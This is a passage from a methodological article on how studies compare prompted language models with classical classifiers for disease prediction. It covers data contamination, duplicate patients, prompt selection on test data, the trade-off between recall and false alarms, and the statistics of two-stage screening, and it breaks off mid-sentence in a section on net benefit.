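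The models chose the right missing value 17% to 23% of the time on the Pima data, where guessing gives 20%, and 44% to 72% of the time on the Adult income table. Silvestri and colleagues count any result significantly above guessing as contamination, which is a loose criterion. Llama-70B scored 72% on real Adult rows, but it also scored 57% on artificial rows that the researchers made by drawing each column's values independently. Much of its success therefore came from knowing which values are common rather than from remembering individual records.

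The negative Pima result doesn't contradict the earlier finding for GPT-4, because it comes from different models. Silvestri and colleagues found stronger signs of contamination in larger models, so today's largest models may well have memorised more than these six.

The evidence for the heart data is weaker. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o recovered the column names of a heart table and produced realistic rows. This shows that the model knew the table's format, but the rows may not be real patients' records.

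In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) were able to directly search the training data of Tabula-8B, an open LLM fine-tuned on about four million tables. They found contamination in eight of the ten test datasets on which the model performed best. All 753 rows of one test table were in the training data with their labels, but under slightly different column names, so a search for exact copies of the file would have missed them.

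They also found that Tabula-8B's accuracy on a stroke table was 94.9%, exactly the same as predicting no stroke for everyone. None of the five earlier papers they surveyed, including *TabLLM*, had compared its model with that rule.

### Duplicate patients

A classical model can't have memorised the Pima file before training, but a patient who appears twice in a table can end up in both the training and test sets. The combined heart table of 1,190 records still has the 272 duplicates that fedesoriano removed, nearly all of them from the Statlog file. Pattabhi found that every matching pair of Statlog and Cleveland records had the same outcome.

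If the 272 duplicates form 272 pairs, 544 records have a twin. In a random split with 80% for training, a test record has a twin in the training set with a probability of

544/1,190 × 952/1,189 ≈ 37%

In Maliha and Kabir's test set of 238 records, that comes to about 87 duplicates of training records. They don't mention removing duplicates. A random forest reproduces most of its training labels, so it probably got nearly all of these 87 right. Its 92.9% accuracy means 221 correct answers, and excluding the 87 duplicates leaves 134 of 151, or about 89%. On this estimate, duplicates added roughly four points to the forest's score, far less than its lead over the LLMs. They would have helped logistic regression (84%) much less, because it can't memorise individual patients.

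Other copies are worse. Pattabhi reports that a Kaggle file with 1,025 rows and 386,000 downloads contains only 302 different patients. A random split therefore puts almost every test patient in the training set too.

Testing a model on a separate file does not keep its training patients out of the test if the files overlap. Hasan, Sahid and colleagues (2024), in *Performance discrepancy mitigation in heart disease prediction for multisensory inter-datasets*, trained models on some of the five heart files and tested them on others, in every combination. Every patient in Statlog is also in Cleveland, so a model trained on Cleveland and tested on Statlog is tested only on patients from its training data.

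The size of the inflation varies from table to table. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, a 2026 benchmark, measured it by adding duplicates to clean data. AUROC rose by up to 0.048, but it had little room to rise where the clean score was already close to 1.

Artificial patients can cause the same problem. Researchers often balance a table with SMOTE, which creates new sick patients by blending the values of similar real ones. If they do this before splitting the table, an artificial patient in the training set may be a blend of real patients in the test set. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* rebuilt such an analysis with about 307,000 people from the 2021 US health survey. Splitting the data before balancing it made every classifier score much lower and removed the apparent lead of one method over the others.

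### Zeros that mean "not measured"

The zeros that stand for missing measurements in the Pima file handicap an LLM more than a random forest. A tree can split the data at a blood pressure of 20, which separates women with no blood pressure measurement from the rest. The training labels then show how many of those women have diabetes, so the forest doesn't need any information about what a blood pressure of 0 would mean. Logistic regression handles the zeros less well because it has one weight per feature and treats missing insulin as extremely low insulin.

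Taken literally, the prompt gives the LLM a description of an impossible patient. A blood pressure of 0 means that the heart has stopped. An insulin value of 0, which almost half of the women in the file have, is more misleading because it suggests a form of diabetes in which the pancreas no longer makes insulin.

The prompt that Bordt and colleagues published includes a 69-year-old woman with skin thickness, insulin and body mass index all given as 0.0, labelled as not having diabetes. Sakib and colleagues don't describe correcting the zeros either. Neither group compared prompts with and without the zeros, so how much they reduce accuracy is unknown. A strong LLM may infer that the values are missing. If its training data included descriptions of the Pima data, it may have memorised this fact, which would partly make up for the bad coding.

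### Choosing the winner on the test set

Researchers who try many prompts and report the best one overstate what it can do, because the winner is partly the prompt that had the most luck with those patients. Suppose that k prompts all have the same true accuracy a, and that each makes independent errors on n patients. The best observed accuracy is then, on average, about

a + m × √(a(1 − a)/n)

where m is the expected maximum of k standard normal values, about 1.4 for eight prompts and 1.8 for 18. With eight prompts, a true accuracy of 70% and 30 patients, the numbers in Maliha and Kabir's LLM test, the best prompt would appear to reach 82%.

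Sakib and colleagues tried 18 combinations of model and prompt on the Pima data. For 768 women, the same formula gives an inflation of about three points. The true figure is probably smaller, because real prompts share many of their errors and differ in quality. Even a smaller inflation could matter here, since the forest led the best LLM by less than two points.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one group of labelled patients and test only the winner on another.

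Classical models should also be chosen without using test results. Maliha and Kabir correctly used only the training data to try 216 settings for their forest. The tuned forest then scored 92.4% on the test set, slightly below the untuned one's 92.9%, and their final comparison lists the untuned result. The difference is a single patient, but it shows how easily test results influence which model a paper presents.

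### Different patients and different information

Sakib and colleagues seem to have tested their LLMs and their forest on different groups of women, and one group may be easier to classify than the other. Testing on separate groups also wastes information, as a made-up example shows. Models A and B are tested on the same 200 patients. Both are right about 130 and both are wrong about 30. Only A is right about another 27, and only B about the remaining 13. A's accuracy is 78.5% and B's is 71.5%.

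McNemar's test uses only the 40 patients on whom the models disagree:

(27 − 13)² / (27 + 13) = 4.9

A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the models were equally accurate. If the same two accuracies had come from two separate groups of 200 patients, the figure would be about 10%. Testing both models on the same patients can therefore provide good evidence of a difference when testing them on separate groups would not.

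The models should also receive the same facts. Maliha and Kabir's forest used the original numbers, but their LLMs read clinical narratives that another LLM call had written from those numbers. When the researchers had an LLM extract the values from the narratives, 94.6% of the fields matched the originals on average, and 55% of the narratives had at least one mismatch. Some mismatches may have come from the extraction, but any errors in the narratives put the LLMs at a disadvantage unrelated to their medical knowledge.

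### A fair comparison

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues came close to a fair comparison in their cancer study, since they used private hospital records and chose their LLM on separate patients. A full specification would be:

1. Use private records or data published after the LLM's training cutoff. If only a public table is available, run memorisation tests and repeat the predictions with slightly changed values. A negative memorisation test doesn't prove that the model has never seen the data.
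2. Check the feature names and labels against the original study, mark missing values as missing, and remove duplicate patients.
3. Split the patients before doing anything else. Choose prompts, features, settings and thresholds, and do any resampling or recalibration, without using the test patients.
4. Give both models the same features and the same number of labelled patients, including those used to choose the prompt.
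5. Test both on the same patients, with enough sick people among them to measure recall. Include logistic regression, a tabular foundation model, and the rules that flag everyone and no one.
6. Publish the four cells of each confusion matrix, the AUROC, calibration results and a confidence interval for the paired difference, along with the exact model version and the number of prompts tried.

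## What the high recall of language models is worth

Someone wrongly cleared of coronary disease may have a heart attack that treatment could have prevented, while a false alarm usually leads to another test and some worry. In several studies, prompted LLMs missed very few sick patients, sometimes fewer than a classical model with a better AUROC. In Kuo and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3 Instant scored at least 90% of the patients who died at 0.5 or higher, while XGBoost did so for only 58%. Supporters of LLMs therefore argue that a less accurate LLM may still be the safer screening tool.

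Missed cases and false alarms should not count equally. But high recall is easy to get by flagging more people, so its value depends on how many false alarms come with it.

### GPT-3.5 on 92 heart patients

In *XAI4LLM*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024) made this case with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They used the 920 heart records from all four UCI sites and filled gaps in 621 of them with values from similar patients. They also trained a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and a small neural network.

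The researchers then added part of what each classical model had learned to the LLM's prompt. They measured how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions and listed the most important ones as "key factors" and "additional factors". GPT-3.5 received the patient's values either one at a time as numbers in a conversation or all together in a narrative, and had to either answer directly or reason step by step. Combining these two formats and two instructions with one of four rankings or no ranking gave 20 zero-shot prompts.

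GPT-3.5 reached the highest recall, 0.980, when it was given the numerical prompt with the random forest's ranking and asked for a direct answer. Its precision was 0.595 and its F3 was 0.921, compared with a recall of 0.882, a precision of 0.849 and an F3 of 0.879 for the random forest itself. The paper concludes that LLMs have "comparable or superior cost-sensitive accuracy".

The published rates fit a test group of 92 patients, 51 of them sick. The counts in this table were reconstructed from those rates, and the last row was calculated for the same patients.

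| Model | Sick patients found (of 51) | False alarms (of 41) | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with the forest's ranking | 50 | 34 | 0.741 | 0.921 |
| Random forest | 45 | 8 | 0.865 | 0.879 |
| LightGBM | 47 | 6 | 0.904 | 0.918 |
| XGBoost | 48 | 6 | 0.914 | 0.936 |
| Flagging everyone | 51 | 41 | 0.713 | 0.926 |

GPT-3.5 found five more sick patients than the random forest but raised 26 more false alarms. GPT-3.5's specificity was 17%. It classified only eight people as healthy, one of whom was sick, while XGBoost classified 38 as healthy, three of whom were sick.

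All these patients had an angiogram, so their doctors had in effect flagged everyone. A model would help such a group by safely sparing some people the procedure. GPT-3.5 would have spared 7 healthy people and XGBoost 35.

Flagging everyone also has a higher F3 than GPT-3.5. F3 treats one missed case as equivalent to nine false alarms, and GPT-3.5 missed one case while raising only seven fewer false alarms than flagging everyone would. Nazary and colleagues included a rule that flagged a random 90% of patients, but it happened to miss eight of the 51 sick people and scored only 0.795. They did not include the rule that flags everyone, which beats all 20 zero-shot prompts on F3 and 13 of them on F1.

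The choice of nine is arbitrary, so it is worth checking other values. Suppose that a missed case is as bad as c false alarms. The total harm is then

- GPT-3.5: c + 34
- XGBoost: 3c + 6
- Flagging everyone: 41

GPT-3.5 does less harm than flagging everyone only if c is below 7, and less harm than XGBoost only if c is above 14. No value of c meets both conditions. Someone who cares enough about missed cases to prefer GPT-3.5 to XGBoost would therefore do less harm by flagging everyone.

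### Where the ranking came from

The prompt contained no labelled patients, but its ranking came from a random forest trained on the labels of roughly 800 patients. A clinic that can write this prompt therefore already has a random forest it could use.

Recall ranged from 58.8% to 98.0% across the 20 prompts, so the headline figure of 98.0% is the best of 20 results on the same small test group. A clinic without labels could use the four prompts that don't include a ranking, which had recall between 78% and 90% and precision between 58% and 67%. The published rates for these four prompts do not fit a group of 92 patients, so they may come from a different test group.

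The strongest evidence for the LLM comes from the few-shot tests. When given 16 labelled patients and XGBoost's feature ranking, GPT-3.5 found all 51 sick patients and raised 30 false alarms. It got the same totals with the neural network's ranking. Its F3 score of 0.944 is higher than XGBoost's and higher than the score from flagging everyone.

The breakdown of the same results by sex covers only 16 women, two of whom were sick. Nazary and colleagues describe the LLM's recall in women as unexpectedly high, but 100% recall here means finding two patients out of two. All four classical models also found both. Missing one, as GPT-3.5 did with the neural network's ranking and no examples, lowers recall to 50%. The results for the 14 healthy women are slightly more informative, with the headline prompt flagging 11 and the random forest flagging two.

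### Comparing models at equal recall

A random forest that misses more patients than an LLM may simply have a higher threshold. Standard software flags a patient when the predicted risk is above 50%, which is the right choice only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed case costs M and a false alarm costs F, flagging a patient with risk p is worthwhile when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, or

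p > F / (F + M)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for flagging a patient is a predicted risk of 10%. Nazary and colleagues scored their models with F3, which uses that weighting, but they do not describe lowering the classical models' thresholds to match.

To compare the models fairly, researchers start with the recall the clinic needs. They lower the classical model's threshold until it reaches that recall on patients outside the test group, then count both models' false alarms on the test patients. They can also fix the number of false alarms and compare recall.

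One pair of results in *XAI4LLM* allows a comparison of false alarms at equal recall. With 16 examples and the random forest's ranking, GPT-3.5 found 48 sick patients, as many as XGBoost, but it raised 24 false alarms while XGBoost raised six.

For the headline prompt, we can estimate the recall XGBoost would reach with as many false alarms as GPT-3.5. XGBoost cleared 38 people, of whom 35 were healthy and three were sick. Flagging a random 80% of them would add 28 false alarms, for a total of 34, and would find 2.4 of the three sick patients on average. Recall would then be 50.4/51, or 98.8%, compared with 98.0% for GPT-3.5. The difference is less than half a patient, so it does not show that XGBoost is better at this number of false alarms, but GPT-3.5's extra recall is no more than XGBoost could gain by flagging more people at random.

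With the best few-shot prompt, GPT-3.5 found all 51 sick patients and raised 30 false alarms. By the same calculation, XGBoost would have found about 50 of the 51.

Lowering XGBoost's threshold should work better than flagging more people at random, because it would first add the people with the highest remaining scores. The paper does not give those scores, so it is unclear how many false alarms XGBoost would produce in finding the last three patients.

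### Thirty patients and a few examples

Using the combined heart data, Maliha and Kabir also found high recall with zero-shot prompts. GPT and Gemini both reached 93.3%, with a precision of 60.9% for GPT and 56.0% for Gemini. Their test group had 30 patients, and the published rates correspond to 15 sick and 15 healthy people:

| Labelled examples | GPT: sick found | GPT: false alarms | Gemini: sick found | Gemini: false alarms |
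|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 15 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

The random forest had almost the same recall, 93.6%, with a precision of 92.8%. It raised false alarms for about 8% of healthy people, compared with 60% for GPT and 73% for Gemini. The forest was tested on a different group and benefited from duplicate patients, but the duplicates are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

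With five labelled examples, chosen to include nearly equal numbers of sick and healthy people, both LLMs' recall fell to 73.3%. Each missed only three more sick patients, which is weak evidence that the examples reduce recall. Even if no other sick patient's result changed, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.25. False alarms also fell, which suggests that the examples made the LLMs less likely to flag anyone.

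Gemini's accuracy rose from 60% to 80% as the number of examples increased to 15, but it also missed more sick patients. A researcher who chose the prompt by accuracy would pick the one with 15 examples, which misses a third of the cases. The zero-shot prompts score higher on F3, but flagging all 30 patients would give a higher F3 (0.91) than any of the eight LLM results.

### LLMs that flag too few people

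Prompted LLMs do not always have high recall. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), LLMs missed most of the people who were later diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The researchers used doctors' notes rather than tables, and excluded notes written after the diagnosis so that the text would not reveal it. Their MIMIC-IV test group included 147 people who were later diagnosed with diabetes and 144 people without diabetes, matched on age, sex and race.

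| Zero-shot LLM | Recall | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 92% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 92% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 83% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Asking Llama-3.1-8B ten times and taking the majority answer lowered its recall to 12%. A different threshold could have raised these figures, but with AUROCs so close to 0.5, it would have added nearly as many false alarms as correct ones.

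The researchers trained their own neural network, HiTGNN, on the order of events in the notes. It had a recall of 52%, a specificity of 72% and an AUROC of 0.67, so the task was difficult for a trained model too.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the operating point depends on the task. The table's Pima figures are reconstructed from Sakib and colleagues' results.

| Data given to Llama-3.1-8B | Share of sick people flagged | Share of healthy people flagged |
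|---|---|---|
| Pima table | 99% | 97% |
| Notes from a private US hospital | 54% | 40% |
| Notes from MIMIC-IV | 27% | 17% |

Chaturvedi and colleagues asked the model to predict the same disease from both sets of notes in the same study, but it flagged about twice as many people at one hospital as at the other. In all three groups, it flagged sick people only slightly to moderately more often than healthy people. A clinic that relied on the model's high recall on the Pima data would be badly wrong about its own patients.

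### A diabetes test on 50,736 people

The largest test of an LLM for screening is in Varadharajulu's master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam. It also used Llama-3.1-8B, but on the 2015 US health survey. The model started with a person's age and sex, then requested more survey answers one at a time until its confidence was high enough to decide.

In early trials, the model answered "no" for almost everyone. Varadharajulu therefore added a constant to the score of the word "yes" before the software converted the scores to probabilities. For the zero-shot prompt, the constant was 2.0. He describes this as doubling the model's tendency to answer "yes", but by his formula, it multiplies the odds of "yes" against "no" by e², or about 7.4. He chose the constants to increase recall, so the high recall in this study resulted partly from that choice rather than from a tendency of the model.

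The few-shot prompt, which used five example patients and a smaller constant of 0.4, had the highest recall. The test group included 7,069 people with diabetes. The costs are based on assumed values of $100 for each false alarm and $10,000 for each missed case, as in the thesis.

| Method | Missed cases | False alarms | Recall | Specificity | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, few-shot | 701 | 27,392 | 90% | 37% | $9.7 million |
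| Llama, zero-shot | 1,252 | 20,685 | 82% | 53% | $14.6 million |
| Random forest | 4,168 | 4,101 | 41% | 91% | $42.1 million |
| Flagging everyone | 0 | 43,667 | 100% | 0% | $4.4 million |

The few-shot prompt flagged two-thirds of all participants, and only 19% of those it flagged had the disease. Varadharajulu recommends the prompt because it was the only method to exceed his required recall of 83% and it cost far less than the random forest.

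Flagging everyone would cost less than half as much as using the few-shot prompt. The thesis rejects this option as "clinically untenable", which may be true if clinics cannot test so many people. But in that case a false alarm costs more than the assumed $100, and the comparison should use a higher figure. The few-shot prompt costs less than flagging everyone only if a missed case costs less than about 23 times as much as a false alarm, whereas the thesis assumes 100 times as much.

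At a ratio of 100 to 1, the threshold formula gives about 1%. The random forest's predicted risks were well calibrated, according to the thesis, so the clinic could have lowered its threshold to that level. The forest would then have flagged nearly everyone. Its $42 million cost comes from using a threshold that does not match the assumed costs.

The forest was better at ranking people, with an AUROC of 0.813 compared with 0.665 for the few-shot LLM. If we assume that the scores of sick and healthy people follow two bell curves of equal width, the forest would raise roughly 22,000 false alarms at 90% recall, about 5,000 fewer than the LLM.

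Another result in the thesis supports the view that the threshold was the problem. Its methods chapter reports a random forest with 78% recall and 69% accuracy, which implies a specificity of about 67%. The zero-shot LLM had slightly higher recall but a specificity of only 53%.

The thesis contains several inconsistencies, so its results call for caution. The abstract gives an AUROC of 0.90 for an LLM that learned which questions to ask, but the results chapter gives 0.43. The thesis also reports a balanced accuracy of 0.856 for the few-shot prompt, but balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, which is 0.64 here. The table above uses the counts of missed cases and false alarms, which agree with the published recall, precision and costs.

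### Why prompts change the operating point

A useful way to understand these changes is to separate the evidence about a patient from the base rate, the share of similar people who have the disease. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds of disease = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the patient's findings are among sick people than among healthy people. Suppose it is 4. With a base rate of 50%, the starting odds are 1 to 1 and the patient's risk is 80%. With a base rate of 10%, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the risk is 31%. At a threshold of 50%, the same patient is flagged in the first case and cleared in the second.

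Changing the assumed base rate multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. This leaves the order of patients and the AUROC unchanged, but it can greatly change recall and specificity. The constant in Varadharajulu's thesis had this effect on the odds for a given set of answers. An LLM may not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but a prompt that changes how common the disease seems should have a similar effect.

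Xu, Janizek and colleagues at Stanford University and Virginia Mason found direct evidence of this in models that read medical images. When given example skin lesion images or chest X-rays, the models picked up from them how common the disease was in each demographic group. A few-shot prompt can therefore change the base rate a model assumes, even if no base rate is written in the prompt.

This could explain Maliha and Kabir's results. Without examples, GPT flagged 23 of the 30 patients and Gemini flagged 25. With five examples, nearly half of them sick, both flagged 16, close to the true number of 15. In the diabetes thesis, three of the five example patients were at high risk, although only 14% of the survey participants had the disease. With these examples, a much smaller constant was enough to make the LLM answer "yes".

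In one extreme case from the thesis, the few-shot LLM classified a man as diabetic from only two facts: he was in his early forties and had high blood pressure. It gave "yes" a probability of 91%, but he did not have diabetes. Among all survey participants with high blood pressure, 24% had diabetes.

The order of the examples can also matter. Szczęsny et al. discuss two known biases of few-shot prompting: LLMs tend to favour the most common label in the prompt (majority label bias) and the labels that come last (recency bias). They propose balancing the classes and alternating examples from the most and least common ones, mainly to improve recall for rare classes. In a medical prompt, this could raise recall by making the disease seem more common than it is, but it could also cause more false alarms.

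These biases may help explain why Gemma's recall rose with one example and fell with three in Sakib and colleagues' tests on the Pima data. A single example gives the model only one label to imitate.

Labelled examples can also help an LLM distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. When Nazary and colleagues added 16 examples to the numerical prompt with XGBoost's ranking, GPT-3.5 found 51 sick patients instead of 42, while false alarms stayed at 30. If the examples had simply made GPT-3.5 more likely to call any patient sick, false alarms would have increased too.

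The format of the patient description also matters. With the random forest's ranking and a direct answer, switching from numbers to a narrative reduced the number of sick patients found from 50 to 39 and the number of false alarms from 34 to 22. The narrative used the documentation's reversed chest-pain names, which may explain part of the drop in recall.

The wording of the question can make a positive answer more likely. Nazary and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a patient was at high or low risk of heart disease, but the label recorded whether a coronary vessel was more than 50% narrowed. A man with chest pain and high cholesterol can reasonably be called "high risk" even if his arteries turn out to be clear.

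Finally, software may have to interpret the model's answer. When GPT-3.5 did not give a clear 0 or 1, the researchers' program searched the response for 30 keywords. If that failed, it used a tool that classifies the tone of a text as positive or negative. Such a tool could easily misclassify a worried description of a healthy patient as a positive diagnosis.

A clinic can adjust a classical model's threshold in small steps. With an LLM that returns only 0 or 1, the clinic can change only the prompt, which may alter both the operating point and how well the LLM distinguishes patients who have the disease from those who don't.

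### How many cases it takes to prove high recall

Suppose a clinic wants to be 95% confident that a model finds more than 95% of sick patients. If the model's true recall were exactly 95%, the probability that it found all n sick patients in a test would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 59:

0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051, 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

The model therefore has to find all 59 sick patients. If it misses one, the clinic needs a test with 93 sick patients, and if it misses two, 124. Healthy patients don't count towards these numbers.

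The next table gives the lowest recall that each result supports with 95% confidence.

| LLM and study | Cases found | Observed recall | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini, zero-shot (Maliha and Kabir) | 14 of 15 | 93.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot with the forest's ranking (Nazary and colleagues) | 50 of 51 | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5, 16 examples with XGBoost's ranking (Nazary and colleagues) | 51 of 51 | 100% | 94.3% |
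| GPT-5.3 Instant, few-shot (Kuo and colleagues) | 85 of 86 | 98.8% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, few-shot (Varadharajulu) | 6,368 of 7,069 | 90.1% | 89.5% |

None of these results, even the one with no missed cases, proves a recall above 95%. The limits for Nazary and colleagues' prompts are too favourable, because those prompts were the best of several tried on the same patients.

At a prevalence of 10%, a clinic needs about 590 labelled patients to get 59 cases on average, and about 690 for a 90% chance of getting at least 59. At the 2.3% rate of dementia among the Dutch patients in Markus and Seinen's study, it would need about 2,600 patients and five years of follow-up.

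Even a good model will often fail this test. A model with a true recall of 98% has only a 30% chance of finding all 59 cases, so a clinic needs considerably more cases to have a good chance of proving such a model's recall.

Recruiting people who already have a diagnosis would provide 59 cases more quickly. But their disease may be more advanced than the disease a screening programme is meant to find, so the model's recall could be lower in practice than in the test. The clinic would still need healthy people to measure false alarms.

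This requirement removes much of the advantage an LLM has when labelled patients are scarce. An LLM can make predictions without labelled patients, but a clinic needs them to measure the LLM's recall. In most of the studies that measured a crossover, the LLM lost its lead over classical models below 50 labelled patients. By that measure, a clinic with 590 would have more than enough to train a classical model instead.

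A classical model must pass the same test on patients outside its training data. With cross-validation, the clinic can use the 590 patients for both training and testing, so using the LLM saves little or no data collection. If the clinic sets aside a separate test group for both models, using the LLM saves only the collection of training data for the classical model.

The clinic would also have to repeat the test if it reworded the prompt or moved to a new version of the LLM. In Nazary and colleagues' study, turning the numbers into a narrative raised missed cases from one to 12.

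## How two-stage screening changes missed cases and false alarms

An LLM that flags most healthy people is hard to use alone. In a two-stage design, a classical model that needs little compute scores everyone and rules out the clear negatives, and the LLM then assesses the rest. The number of missed cases and false alarms depends on what the clinic does when the two models' predictions differ.

### Series and parallel rules

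Under the series rule, which statisticians also call "believe the negative", the clinic flags a patient only if both models do. Under the parallel rule, or "believe the positive", the clinic flags a patient if either model does. The design described above follows the series rule, because the LLM rechecks only the patients whom the classical model flagged and can clear them. If the LLM instead rechecks the patients whom the classical model cleared, the clinic is using the parallel rule.

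Let r₁ and s₁ be the recall and specificity of the classical model, and r₂ and s₂ those of the LLM. Their errors are independent if, among sick people, the LLM is equally likely to flag those whom the classical model found and those whom it missed, and if the same holds among healthy people. In that case:

| Rule | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Series | r₁r₂ | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) |
| Parallel | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | s₁s₂ |

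If the errors are not independent, the LLM's overall rates have to give way to its rates among the patients it actually sees:

- Series recall = r₁ × P(LLM flags | sick, classical model flags)
- Series specificity = 1 − (1 − s₁) × P(LLM flags | healthy, classical model flags)
- Parallel recall = 1 − (1 − r₁) × P(LLM clears | sick, classical model clears)
- Parallel specificity = s₁ × P(LLM clears | healthy, classical model clears)

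Thompson (2003) writes the parallel rule this way in *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of a sequence of tests*. The formulas hold for any pair of models. Since a probability is never more than 1, series recall is never higher than r₁, so even a perfect LLM cannot find a sick patient whom the classical model has already excluded. For the same reason, the parallel rule's specificity is never higher than either model's.

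According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, series recall is at least r₁ + r₂ − 1, where r₁ and r₂ are the two models' recalls, and the parallel rule's false-positive rate is at most the sum of the two models' false-positive rates.

### An illustrative screening of 10,000 adults

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 adults have a disease. The classical model has a recall of 98% and a specificity of 50%. The LLM has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 40%, close to GPT's zero-shot result on Maliha and Kabir's 30 patients. These figures are invented, and we assume for now that the two models' errors are independent.

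The classical model flags 980 sick and 4,500 healthy people, 5,480 in all. It clears the other 4,520, of whom 20 are sick.

In the series design, the LLM assesses the 5,480 flagged people. It keeps the flag on 931 of the 980 sick people (95%) and 2,700 of the 4,500 healthy ones (60%). The clinic misses 69 cases because the classical model excluded 20 and the LLM cleared 49.

In the parallel design, the LLM assesses the 4,520 excluded people instead. It finds 19 of the 20 missed cases and raises another 2,700 false alarms, which brings the totals to 999 cases and 7,200 false alarms. Only 1,801 of the 10,000 people do not need a follow-up test.

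| Design | Cases found | False alarms | LLM calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model alone | 980 | 4,500 | 0 |
| LLM alone | 950 | 5,400 | 10,000 |
| Series | 931 | 2,700 | 5,480 |
| Parallel | 999 | 7,200 | 4,520 |

Reversing the order of the two models does not change the final decisions. If the LLM goes first in the series design, it flags 6,350 people, and the classical model then reduces them to the same 931 cases and 2,700 false alarms. But when the LLM goes first, it has to assess all 10,000 people, instead of 5,480 in the series design or 4,520 in the parallel design.

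This is true only if each model applies the same rule to a patient whether it is used first or second. Prevalence is 18% among the people the classical model flags, instead of 10%. If the prompt includes this higher prevalence or the patient's earlier positive result, the LLM may flag more people.

Sometimes the LLM has to run first because the data are text. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026), an LLM screened every note with a recall of 97% to 98%, and a trained classifier then made the final decision.

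*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, describes the usual sequence of two tests as a highly sensitive one followed by a highly specific one. The second can be more expensive because fewer people need it. An LLM with high recall and low specificity is poorly suited to be the second test. In the example, it confirms three out of every five false alarms from the first stage.

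### When both models miss the same patients

Two models given the same patient's row will probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, both would give a low risk score to someone with early disease and nearly normal laboratory values. Markus and Seinen found a moderate correlation between their two models' scores, but they measured it across sick and healthy people together. Missed cases and false alarms in two-stage screening depend on the correlation within each group.

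Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain how to include it. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' yes-or-no answers among sick people, then

series recall = r₁r₂ + ρ√(r₁(1 − r₁)r₂(1 − r₂))

For healthy people, a similar term adds to the share whom both models flag. The next table applies the same correlation to both groups in the example. The last row shows the greatest overlap possible with these recalls and specificities.

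| Correlation | Series: cases found | Series: false alarms | Parallel: cases found | Parallel: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 931 | 2,700 | 999 | 7,200 |
| 0.3 | 940 | 3,361 | 990 | 6,539 |
| 0.5 | 946 | 3,802 | 984 | 6,098 |
| Greatest overlap | 950 | 4,500 | 980 | 5,400 |

Correlation between the two models' errors increases the series rule's recall, because the classical model has already missed more of the sick people whom the LLM would miss. But it also makes the LLM worse at removing false alarms. At the greatest overlap, the LLM removes no false alarms and still misses 30 of the cases that the classical model found.

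Correlation between the two models harms the parallel design more. With a correlation of 0.3, the LLM still finds 95% of all sick people but only about half of the 20 sick people the classical model excluded. With a correlation of 0.5, it finds about four of those 20. An LLM's overall recall therefore doesn't reliably predict how many missed cases it would recover.

Fanshawe and colleagues show this with real data. Patients with bowel symptoms took a stool test for hidden blood twice, and either positive result counted. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers and had a specificity of 90.1%. If the errors were independent, the two tests together would have a recall of 99.0% and a specificity of 81.1%. Instead, recall stayed at 90.0%, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first, and specificity was 86.4%. The recall figure is very uncertain because there were only ten cancers.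 The specificity figure is much more reliable because it is based on 1,299 people without cancer. Among them, repeating the test added 48 false alarms, compared with about 116 expected if the errors were independent.

Repeating one test is an extreme case. Two different readers can agree on the sick while making mostly different mistakes on the healthy, which is ideal for the series rule. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* that, for several families of score distributions, the series rule performs better as correlation rises among the sick and falls among the healthy. The opposite holds for the parallel rule.

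They also tested the theory on mammograms, with an AI program clearing some images and the radiologists' decisions counting only for the rest. In data from Emory University in Atlanta, the correlation between the program's and the radiologists' decisions was 0.40 for images with cancer and 0.09 for the others. The radiologists alone had a recall of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.8%. At one threshold, the program alone had a recall of 85% and a specificity of 50%. If their decisions were independent, the two in series would have a recall of 65% and a specificity of 88%. The actual recall was higher, at 70%, and the actual specificity was 88%.

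A different, commercial program worked even better on data from Stockholm, where it was more accurate than the radiologists. When it ruled out about half of the women without cancer, recall fell by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of four breast-density groups, and specificity rose by 4 to 7 points. These results assume that radiologists would keep the same threshold if they knew a program had already removed the easiest cases, but Mastrianni and colleagues consider that unlikely.

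Correlation can also be negative. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a Covid-19 antibody test and a test for the virus itself. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the virus test is likely to be negative. The parallel rule suits such a pair because each test finds people the other misses. An LLM and a classical model given the same laboratory values on the same day have no comparable reason to disagree.

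### Net benefit

The series design has fewer false alarms and the parallel design fewer missed cases, so choosing between them requires a view on how bad each error is. Net benefit expresses this view through t, the lowest risk of disease at which a follow-up test is worthwhile:

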